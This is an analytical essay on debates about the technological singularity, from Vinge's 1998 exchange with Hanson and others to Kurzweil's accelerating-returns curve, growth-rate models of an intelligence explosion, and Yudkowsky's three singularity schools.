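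Bostrom recognized that someone could know all this and still know little. If the value were pleasure, it might be very hard to compute which arrangement of matter would produce the most of it, and no one today could imagine how the resulting experiences would feel. He granted that posthumans might in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this would prevent us from predicting many aspects of posthuman behavior.

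The track hypothesis depends heavily on the builders making no mistake. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give the machine values nobody intended. His only reason for finding a superintelligence devoted solely to turning the matter of the universe into park benches implausible was that it was hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one, and that reason doesn't apply to one built by accident. If such accidents are likely, a survey of what influential people value is a poor guide to the outcome, and there are very many possible tracks.

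Mistakes aside, few people want as much as possible of any single thing. A person who cares about pleasure usually also cares about fairness, friendship and being left alone, and will accept less of one for more of another. These mixed values may not single out any one state of the universe as best. The hypothesis is still the most constructive proposal in the exchange, because it replaces a question about what an unknown mind would think with one about what known people want and how competent they are.

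### Goldfish and butterflies

In his comment, Hanson attacked the comparison Vinge relied on most, that superhumans would be to people as people are to goldfish. He argued that it places all creatures on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that none of them can understand anything much higher up. He drew instead on computer science, logic and the study of language, which distinguish general systems, able to express a very wide range of claims, from far more restricted ones. In his view, humans became general in this sense when they acquired general language, and a goldfish fails to understand us because it seems incapable of understanding anything abstractly.

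Hanson pointed out that even some really stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail. Humans have general language, many other powerful skills, and a fairly mature science of minds. He concluded that we can already understand much about a wide variety of possible minds, including many more capable than ours. The best account of some new mind might require concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. Groups could also understand more than a single person, just as they already manage systems too complex for any one member.

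In another comment, Damien Sullivan made this argument more formally. He thought that many people, at least, can act as a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A superhuman mind might have far more memory and speed, but he compared this to the difference between an early personal computer and a later one. He thought its ideas would be permanently out of reach only if the gap were something like that between a computer and a wristwatch. He had seen no evidence of such a gap above us, though he added that he might never know if he was wrong.

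Universality guarantees less than it seems to, because the idealized machine has unlimited time and memory. Suppose a superhuman mind proves a theorem in a quadrillion steps, each obvious. A person who checked one step every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years. She could understand the proof in principle, just as a computer could in principle solve Nielsen's circuit problem. Hanson might answer that she needs only the main idea, which is usually much shorter than the proof. That is true of most proofs people have found, but people could find those proofs partly because the main ideas were short.

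Hanson's argument also concerns what people could understand if someone explained it to them. If he is right, we are like Vinge's Mark Twain rather than his goldfish. But no superhuman existed in 1998 to do the explaining, so Hanson had a good answer to the claim that the later world would be permanently unintelligible and a weaker one to the claim that nobody could foresee it.

He did not claim to see far into the future, however. He expected new kinds of mind within a century and thought they might make the future even harder to foresee. He objected only to the "opaque wall" that Vinge had described. "I see no sharp horizon," he wrote, arguing that our view of the future fades gradually, as it always has. He added that Vinge had used present-day concepts of mind to work out how different future minds might be, even though those concepts were supposed to be useless for this.

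Hal Finney, whom Hanson had also invited, argued on the list that creatures without any understanding can still predict us. An insect probably doesn't understand anything, but its instincts contain a working model of its world. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, including people. Its model of us is limited but correct, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have models good enough to thrive around us. Finney suggested that we might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

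The butterfly is right about us because we resemble other large animals, which its ancestors had millions of years to learn about while many of them died. Insects do much worse with things that only humans make. Moths circle electric lamps, and roaches eat poisoned bait. If the comparison holds, we could expect to be right about superhuman minds where they resemble agents we already know, such as in needing energy, but we would have no warning of dangers unlike any we have met.

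Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favored the strong version of the unknowability claim, but said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect, and the superhuman would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It would unconsciously collect and compare vast amounts of information, and a fairly ordinary conscious mind would decide what to do with the results. He thought our own minds already work somewhat like this.

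Sullivan observed on the list that the chief executive of a large company makes decisions based on more analysis than any person could perform. People had also told him that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747. These examples make a superhuman mind much easier to imagine, but only slightly easier to predict. An employee may know her chief executive's character very well and still be unable to guess his next decision, because she hasn't seen the reports on his desk.

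### Singularity or horizon

The theorist Alexander Chislenko, whose comment was among the thirteen, wanted to replace the word "singularity" with "Concept Horizon". A horizon depends on the observer, so different people would reach theirs at different points, and it would keep moving ahead of them. He wrote that most people had already reached theirs, because they had no useful model of the civilization they lived in. A future full of smarter people and machines would confuse them about as much as the present did, and would only change at a different speed. Michael Lorrey, a subscriber to the list, similarly argued that people whose intelligence grew as they approached the singularity would always see further ahead, so they would never reach it.

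If Chislenko is right, calling the later world unknowable makes sense only if we say to whom. This would correct Vinge's more sweeping statements, but it wouldn't help today's forecasters, because they can't see what later observers will be able to see.

Near the end of the two weeks, Vinge agreed that anyone who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggested the technological changes of the past, which flexible human minds had been able to absorb, whereas he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also suggested that the traveler who arrives is the same one who set out. To explain why this might be false, he returned to his comparison with an embryo and pointed to computer networks in which processes come and go. If some of those processes had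 human intelligence or more, he found it hard to see the result as "us" moving along to better things. He granted that "horizon" had the advantage of implying that change continues.

Chislenko had anticipated the worry about identity. He advised people to discard the idea of a fixed self and think of themselves as processes. This might reconcile a person to being transformed, but it wouldn't help her know what the process would later become.

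The software developer Peter McCluskey, who also commented, disliked the word "singularity" for a different reason. He thought its mathematical associations encouraged apocalyptic expectations, and suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge conceded that the term's greatest weakness was that it suggested something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He had taken it from general relativity to mean a point where a simple model breaks down and people need a more complicated description. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) repeated that a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost and that nothing there has to be infinite.

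This explanation drops the infinity, but it also weakens the claim that the aftermath is unknowable. If a place requires a more complicated description, such a description is presumably possible. "Singularity" in this sense means that our present models will fail, which is much weaker than saying that nobody could construct a better one beforehand.

### "Qualitatively less understandable"

Vinge opened his replies by reducing his position to two points. The creation of superhuman intelligence appears to be "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and once such intelligence existed, progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

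Both claims are weaker than what Vinge had written in 1993. He had called the singularity inevitable then, but in 1998 he called its first step plausible. During the discussion he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome and no singularity at all as the second most likely, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. He also now claimed that the singularity would be harder to understand than the steam engine or the telephone. Something can be harder to understand than those inventions and still be partly intelligible, so none of the predictions that Bostrom, Hanson and Nielsen defended would refute this claim.

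Vinge also attached a short essay from 1996, which he jokingly offered as one "possible flavor of unknowability". He noted that people fear the posthuman era because they reason from how humans treat animals, and he suggested bacteria and business corporations as better models. Bacteria of very different kinds exchange genes, so useful solutions survive even when the bacteria that evolved them are outcompeted. Companies merge, divide and fail, but few of the people in them die as a result. A worldwide network of superhuman minds might compete in the same way, where the losers continue to take part and minds grow or break up to suit the task. Vinge reached this fairly hopeful forecast by the method his critics recommended, starting from familiar systems and asking which of their features would carry over.

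Hanson wrote on September 7 that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge "for some reason" still liked the word. Hanson accepted the milder wording, arguing that most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants survived and kept improving their technology for another billion years, superhuman machines might well appear and their world might be very hard for us to envision. He found Vinge's view radical because Vinge expected within a few decades what others thought possible over a billion years, so he wanted to spend the rest of the discussion on speed.

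On September 16, Vinge restated his two points and added that they did not specify or restrict what the posthuman world would be like. He wrote that he enjoyed speculating about it, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" and gave up. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to support it, but now concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." Hanson said that Vinge had dramatic opinions about when and how fast the changes would come, but was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them.

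The complaint is a little unfair to Vinge, who had answered thirteen critics at length and had warned Hanson that teaching might make his replies slow or brief, but it is justified on the unknowability claim. Vinge never said how much less understandable the new kinds of progress would be, to whom, or how an observer could tell, so Hanson could accept the milder claim without changing any of his views.

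Yudkowsky explained the lack of progress differently. He wrote that the debate came down either to how a specific AI would work, which was an argument about real things, or to "battling analogies", which nobody could resolve. The discussion's analogies to goldfish, insects, embryos and corporations support his diagnosis. On the last day, Mitchell Porter, another commentator, joked that he had listed the possibilities, flipped a coin, and could now confirm that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible to humans.

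The exchange did not change Vinge's mind for good. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more convinced than most people that nobody could see past the singularity. He compared this to a goldfish's inability to understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

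## Disputes over whether accelerating growth makes the event certain, 1998 to 2026

Hanson had wanted Vinge to derive the speed of the transition from a theory of growth, but Vinge never did. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had worked on speech recognition, offered such a theory in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that technology continues an acceleration that began with the first living cells, and that it will carry intelligence far past the human level within this century. He used "singularity" differently from Vinge, to mean technological change so fast that it amounts to a break in human history. He expected this change to include superhuman minds but to come from many technologies advancing together.

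### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argued that an evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to make the next. Engineers design new computers on the ones they already have, so their rate of progress is proportional to what they have achieved, which makes growth exponential. He added a second feedback in which people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, so the percentage rate of growth itself rises exponentially. This "double exponential" growth eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential, but it is still finite at every date.

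He measured the progress of technology as a whole by how often one basic approach replaces another, and he thought this rate was doubling every decade. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. A steady doubling every ten years would give only about 14,800 years, and his figure is higher because it allows for the doubling time to shrink. But nobody has a unit for measuring progress, just as Henry Adams had none for measuring thought.

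Kurzweil had much better data for computing. He took 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century and plotted how many calculations per second each gave for $1,000. This number had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. He fitted the formula

calculations per second = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11),

where Y is the year. It gives one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and 2.5 billion a second for 2000. He put the human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. On this curve, $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049.

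He pointed out that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would barely move these dates. If a brain did a thousand times more computing than he thought, the first date would slip by only eight or nine years. Because the curve is so steep, the forecast depends little on the brain estimate and heavily on the curve itself. The formula requires computing per dollar to improve by a factor of about 10^17 between 2000 and 2049, several hundred times the improvement over the whole previous century.

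Kurzweil also tried to derive the curve and made a small algebra error. His equations lead to a double exponential if spending on computers grows exponentially, but the formula he printed for that case reduces to growth like e^(t²). That is the same shape as Ord's example of a curve that people mistake for a hyperbola.

The date most often linked with Kurzweil, 2045, comes from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He chose it because he estimated that machines built that year would have a billion times the capacity of all the human brains of 2005. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that people will by then have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, and his earlier date of 2029 for an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". It treats his law of accelerating returns as an attempt to prove the singularity inevitable.

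Kurzweil's date of 2045 marks the point where a smooth curve passes a round number, and nothing in the mathematics singles out that year. He acknowledged that the curve has no break and that growth only looks infinite to people who cannot keep up. If capacity doubles every year, lowering the threshold from a billion to a million moves the singularity ten years earlier, and raising it to a trillion moves it ten years later.

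Kurzweil disagreed with Vinge about whether anyone could predict life after the Singularity. When he wrote his first book in the 1980s, he had found it hard to see past the arrival of superhuman machines. Twenty years later, he believed that human powers of abstraction were good enough for "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". People would live mostly in virtual reality, he wrote, and most intelligence would be nonbiological. The new minds would seem like devoted servants to people who chose to stay biological, but this service would take up only a trivial part of the minds' powers. Civilization would remain human because the machines would descend from human designs. The growth curve supports none of these predictions because it forecasts only computing power. Kurzweil had to assume separately that people would merge with the machines and that the machines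 would still care about them.

### S-curves and chosen trends

Exponential growth usually stops. Kurzweil's example is rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran short. He accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as it nears its limit. He wrote that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. But engineers switch to a new technology when the old one is exhausted. They had gone from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips next. Growth could therefore continue across the series, and he thought computing would not reach the physical limits of matter and energy for more than a century.

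This is a good answer to anyone who expects growth to end with Moore's law, but it is weaker as proof that growth must continue. Kurzweil counted at least four successful changes of technology. If each change had a one in five chance of failing, four successes in a row would still happen 41 percent of the time. Room for improvement also doesn't guarantee that somebody will find the improvement on schedule.

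Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts by fitting S-curves, argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of such a curve for an exponential. The two are very hard to tell apart early on, because a quantity on the standard S-curve is only 1 percent below the matching exponential when it reaches 1 percent of its ceiling, and 10 percent below when it reaches 10 percent. A forecaster with noisy data could easily miss a ceiling fewer than seven doublings away. This also limits what Modis can conclude, since the same early data cannot show that a ceiling is near.

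His other complaint, about how Kurzweil chose milestones, is more damaging. Kurzweil's charts of evolution and history plot the time between great events, from the first cells to the personal computer, and the gaps shrink steadily toward the present. This pattern can arise simply because people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian lists ten important events from the last century, ten from the nine centuries before that, and ten from the nine thousand years before those. The gaps will shrink toward the present whatever happened, and a historian using the same method in 1500 would have found history speeding up toward 1500. Kurzweil used fifteen lists by different compilers to guard against his own bias, but this does not help if all the compilers remember recent events best. The data on computers avoid this problem because calculations per second are the same unit in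 every decade.

Computing might still be the wrong thing to measure. Alexander Chislenko wrote in his 1998 comment that people pay the most attention to trends that are about to peak. They had first watched population, which for a time followed von Foerster's hyperbolic law. When its growth slowed, they turned to energy consumption, then to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. He thought a projection without an analysis of its causes was just a mental exercise, and recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He wrote that a million times more computing power would yield "a lot of very fast insects" if the program running on it had the intelligence of an insect.

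Vinge granted that people favor the trend of the moment, but replied that computing objectively deserved attention because it was plausibly connected to the creation of superhuman minds. This is the right kind of reply because it explains why the trend in computing matters more than the trend in energy use. However, it bases the case on the connection between hardware and intelligence rather than on the growth curve.

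### Easy gains and slow institutions

Hanson's 1998 objection concerned the feedback itself. He imagined an engineer who redesigns herself to be 1 percent smarter and then repeats the task. If the first round takes a year and the task never gets harder, each round takes 1 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many rounds fit into 101 years. But if the task becomes 1 percent harder every time, each round takes a full year and her intelligence grows at a steady 1 percent a year. If it becomes 2 percent harder every time, her growth slows.

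Hanson thought tasks usually do get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of further schooling eventually falls. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen at a steady pace for a century. Design software had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become more complicated. Kurzweil's doubling times, which fell from three years to one, seem to contradict this last example, but he was measuring calculations per dollar over a century, while Hanson was measuring the recent pace of the chip industry.

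Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from a higher rate of growth. A machine that halves the cost of some kinds of thinking makes the economy larger once, but it may then grow no faster than before. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) noted that population had doubled about every 70 years and consumption per person about every 35, so total consumption had doubled about every 23 years, while computing power had doubled every two years. In the email discussion, Hal Finney suggested that computers would soon outweigh human brains in total thinking power, so that problem-solving would grow as fast as computing. Hanson answered that even this would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

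Hanson did not expect growth to stay slow forever. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Growth in each period was roughly a hundred times as fast as in the one before. He thought this weakly suggested that another period might begin within a century, with an economy that doubled in days. On this model, steady growth is no evidence against a sudden jump, because growth was also steady before the earlier jumps. But there have been only two such jumps, and they give no indication of what would cause a third.

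Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, accepted that people would build machines of human intelligence but doubted almost everything that Vinge expected to follow. In a 1998 comment, he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He noted that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves much smarter. He argued that even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that to change the world it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work.

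Vinge gave no new argument against this, and said that he hoped for a slow transition.

More discussed the subject again in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a published conversation. He thought a surge was highly likely, no earlier than 2020 and probably by 2100, but not inevitable, because biological weapons might destroy humanity or the culture might turn against change. He worried that people who thought the singularity was fixed would wait for it as if for salvation. He said he already knew life-extension enthusiasts who neglected to exercise because they expected medicine to cure aging in time.

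Kurzweil replied that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had not slowed the underlying trends at all. He compared laws and ethical objections to stones in a river, with progress flowing around them. The history he cited is evidence that computing can survive a disrupted economy, but it has little bearing on More's two cases. Governments at war pay for faster machines, so a war is a poor model of a society that has decided it doesn't want them. And no record of past growth could include a war that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to compile it.

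### Software and the brain

Kurzweil agreed that faster hardware does not by itself make a mind. Vinge thought this was the most likely reason the singularity would fail to happen. In his 1998 reply to More, he introduced a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which held that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. He imagined explaining in 2050 why everyone should have seen that the singularity was impossible. His explanation would be that every attempt to build a large, complex system had collapsed. The year 2000 bug, which programmers were hurrying to fix when he wrote, would look like the first famous example.

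He suggested watching how programmers built their systems. If they kept engineering them step by step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to methods more like biology, with results that nobody could predict exactly, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems as they describe animals. He added that people had trusted their lives to unpredictable animals before, and gave Lassie as an example. Developers now train the leading AI models on data instead of writing out their behavior, which is much closer to the second description.

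Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described the failure in more detail. In his scenario, projects meant to exploit better hardware fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then stop paying for hardware they can't use, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no one has reached a physical barrier. Eventually basic research stagnates too. Vinge called these years the "Age of Failed Dreams", and pictured aging enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around old people's homes, asking where the singularity was.

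The story reverses Kurzweil's second feedback. Kurzweil assumed that cheaper computing attracts more spending, which pays for further progress. If nobody has a use for the extra computing, spending falls and progress stops. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Because he allowed for nuclear war and other disasters, this was a much weaker claim than saying the singularity was inevitable.

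Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the software needed for the singularity would not be ready by 2045. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, programmers would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, or a way to copy brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Understanding the brain in time would require science to accelerate massively, but Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer.

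Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. He mainly argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed. The genome that guides its growth compresses to about 50 million bytes, far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of a few designs repeated many times. He also recalled that when the project to read the human genome began, skeptics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of the time, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

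The genome argument limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but short instructions can be very hard to understand. The genome produces a brain only through years of growth inside a body, and nobody can work out the finished brain by reading the code. The comparison with the genome project is also imperfect, because those researchers knew from the start what they had to do and needed only to do it faster. Allen and Greaves were probably right that neuroscience would be slow, but this mattered less than they thought, because engineers took the remaining route and built today's AI systems from scratch, without a detailed model of the brain.

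### One equation for the dispute

Much of this disagreement comes down to how much each further amount of research achieves. Let R be all the research done so far, and let A be the capability of AI, measured by how much research it can do in a year. Suppose that A grows as R^r, so that doubling the total research multiplies capability by 2^r. Once AI does all the research, the amount added each year is proportional to A:

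R' = c·R^r,

where c is a constant. This is the growth law behind the hyperbolic curve, with r in place of the 2. Each doubling of R takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Gain in capability by then | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 years | 128 times | Percentage growth keeps falling |
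| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 1,024 times | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 4,096 times | Infinite after 7.7 years |

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved this equation years before Kendiukhov and also found that any exponent above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. The mathematical threshold at 1 is exact but would be hard to detect in practice, because growth with r at 0.99 and growth with r at 1.01 would look almost the same for many doublings, and both would look exponential.

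Even if r is 0.7, capability grows without limit and eventually passes the human level. A low r therefore counts against an intelligence explosion but not against superhuman machines. Anyone who argues from diminishing returns that machines will never surpass people needs a further argument, such as Modis's ceiling.

The positions in the dispute correspond to different values of r. In Kurzweil's simplest model, computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge, so r is exactly 1. He called this assumption conservative because inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumed this multiplication, with each addition to knowledge multiplying the speed of computers. Under that assumption, speed follows an ordinary Moore's law if humans add knowledge at a steady pace, but becomes infinite on a definite date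 if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed. Kurzweil did not believe in such an infinity, but he avoided it only by using an assumption he considered too cautious.

Finney objected that knowledge would not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and a growing number of computers would be harder to coordinate. Hanson complained that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. Showing that an equation with a singularity in it describes the world is harder than writing one down.

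The writer and technologist Ramez Naam, quoted by Gwern, argued that building a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard as building one of intelligence 1. If the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only a successor 70 percent as intelligent as itself. This arithmetic is inconsistent, because by the same rule the human team could never have built a machine twice as intelligent as itself. If we assume that the team did, and that difficulty still rises with the square, the AI's successor is 41 percent more intelligent than the AI, the next machine is 19 percent more intelligent than that, and the series levels off at four times the human team's intelligence. Naam's conclusion that there would be no runaway still holds, but the machines never get worse. In the equation, his square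 corresponds to an r of 0.5. The series levels off because the calculation gives each generation a single attempt. If research accumulates, growth continues ever more slowly.

### Estimates of r and the supply of computing

While people still do the research, one can estimate r by dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research behind it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, an increase of nearly 7 percent a year. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of roughly 5.

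In Hanson's example, chip designers did face harder and harder tasks, as he said, and their better tools did not speed up Moore's law. But the returns to their research were still far above the level needed for a runaway. The figure for those returns counts transistors, however, and a chip with twice as many does not do twice as much research. If Vinge's logarithmic law were true, it would do only slightly more.

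For AI, the relevant technology is software, meaning the methods that get more capability out of the same hardware. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated its r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from studies comparing improvements in algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort, then adjusted the results by judgment. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Spreading the odds evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale gives a probability of about 58 percent that r is above 1. Each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last at the bottom of the range and a sixth as long at the top.

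Davidson and Houlden also assumed that r would fall as software approached its limits, so progress in their model never becomes infinite. If AI took over the research, they thought it about 60 percent likely that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about 20 percent likely that more than ten years of progress would. The burst they describe eventually runs out, which makes it closer to More's surge than to Moravec's infinity.

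More's point about experiments still applies. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power that greater intelligence can't immediately supply. Suppose that research depends on both thinking and computing for experiments, and that a 1 percent increase in thinking alone raises research output by 0.7 percent. Then the exponent in the equation becomes 0.7 × r instead of r. With an r of 1.2, the exponent would be 0.84, and growth would slow down instead of exploding. Growth could run away on a fixed stock of computers only if r exceeded 1.43.

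The extent to which thinking can replace experiments therefore matters as much as r. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing could substitute for each other, so many more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of machines. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing ever larger models, the result reversed, and adding researchers without adding computing achieved little. With data from only four companies over about ten years, it is hard to say which model is right.

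The supply of computing power will not stay fixed, however. If the computing available for experiments doubled every year in the example above, total research would settle into doubling about every six and a half months. That growth would be exponential, so it would not reach infinity in a finite time, though it would be much faster than the world economy has ever grown. Its pace would depend on how quickly people could pay for and build chip factories, data centers and power stations.

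## Whether one can be sure of the event and ignorant of what follows

Even if someone settled the dispute about growth and showed that superhuman intelligence would almost certainly exist by 2060, she could consistently say that she had no idea what the world would be like afterward. Suppose a thousand different worlds might follow. She can give the arrival of superhuman intelligence by 2060 a probability of 0.95 and treat the thousand worlds as equally likely if it happens. Each world then has a probability of 0.00095, and the remaining 0.05 goes to futures in which superhuman intelligence does not arrive by 2060. Lottery players are similarly almost certain that the draw will take place but have almost no idea which numbers will win.

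The two beliefs do restrict what else she can believe. Let X be any statement about 2060, for example that France will have a president. Its probability is

P(X) = P(E)·P(X if E) + P(not E)·P(X if not E).

Suppose she thinks X is 90 percent likely without superhuman intelligence and gives it only even odds with it. If she gives E a 95 percent chance, she must give X a 52 percent chance. Her uncertainty about what follows E therefore makes her uncertain about 2060 in general. By the same equation, someone who is 90 percent sure that France will have a president in 2060, but would give it only even odds if E happened, cannot consistently give E more than a 20 percent chance.

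### Where the claims conflict

The two claims conflict when somebody describes the event partly by its results. Vinge's statement that "the human era will be ended" could mean only that people will no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth, which follows directly from the arrival of superhuman minds. It could also mean that people will no longer decide what happens. That is a further forecast, since the docile machine Good described in 1965 would have surpassed everyone and still followed instructions. Most drastically, it could mean extinction, which Vinge listed only as a possibility. He seems to have meant at least that people would lose control, and so he claimed to know the answer to perhaps the most important political question about the aftermath. Someone who holds the strong form of the unknowability claim can accept only the first reading.

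Forecasters also run into trouble when they carry a trend past the threshold. Kurzweil expected machines to match people by 2029, and he got his date of 2045 for the singularity by continuing the same curve for another sixteen years. Machines would be doing much of the engineering during those years, so the curve is a forecast of what they will achieve. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Yudkowsky called this kind of extrapolation "just plain weird" because "smarter-than-human AI breaks your graphs."

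Kurzweil could answer that the curve had already continued through several changes of technology. But people did the design work through all of them, so the record is weak evidence about a period in which machines do it. Anyone who says the curve will bend sharply upward is also making a forecast about superhuman minds, and needs evidence for it.

### Three schools

In "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky had earlier sorted these ideas into schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

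| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own past will expect too little of it | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman one would do, so the later future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
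| Intelligence Explosion | More intelligent minds will be better at creating minds more intelligent still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence soon rises far above the human level | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thinks the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. He found it annoying when people mashed all three schools together into "Singularity paste".

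He is right that the core claims support each other if "support" means only that each makes the others somewhat more likely. Faster technological change would probably bring superhuman minds sooner, and those minds would probably speed up change again. But a person can accept one core claim and reject another. Sandberg's linear model of machine progress, for instance, leads to superhuman machines without any acceleration.

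The strong claims conflict to different degrees. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which implies that progress will be much faster than the old curve. Both contradictions disappear if the forecaster uses the curve only to estimate when the first superhuman mind will arrive, as Vinge roughly did in 1993.

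Yudkowsky gave no example for the remaining pair, Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion, although their conflict is the hardest to avoid. If the future after the first superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict, as proponents of the strong Intelligence Explosion claim do, that this mind will improve itself, that the improvements will build on one another, or that they will come quickly. Vinge needed both schools because he relied on an explosion to turn slightly superhuman machines into incomprehensible ones, but he could combine the two consistently only by dropping the claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable.

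The strong Event Horizon claim also rests on a faulty inference. Its supporters argue that a person could predict the chess moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only if they played as well as Deep Blue. They conclude that nobody can predict anything about a world that contains superhuman minds. The premise is nearly true, but it is about individual moves, while the conclusion covers everything that results from them.

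### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. He is too weak a player to tell their styles apart. In any given position he would guess the same move for both of them, the best one he could find himself. So the belief doesn't change which move he expects next, but it does lead him to expect that Kasparov will win.

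The Elo system, which chess players use to rate one another, shows how strong such an expectation can be. It gives every player a number based on past results. If A and B have the ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's figure to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. Suppose that A has a rating of 2,800 and B a rating of 2,000. The lead is 800 points, so the exponent is −2, and A's expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

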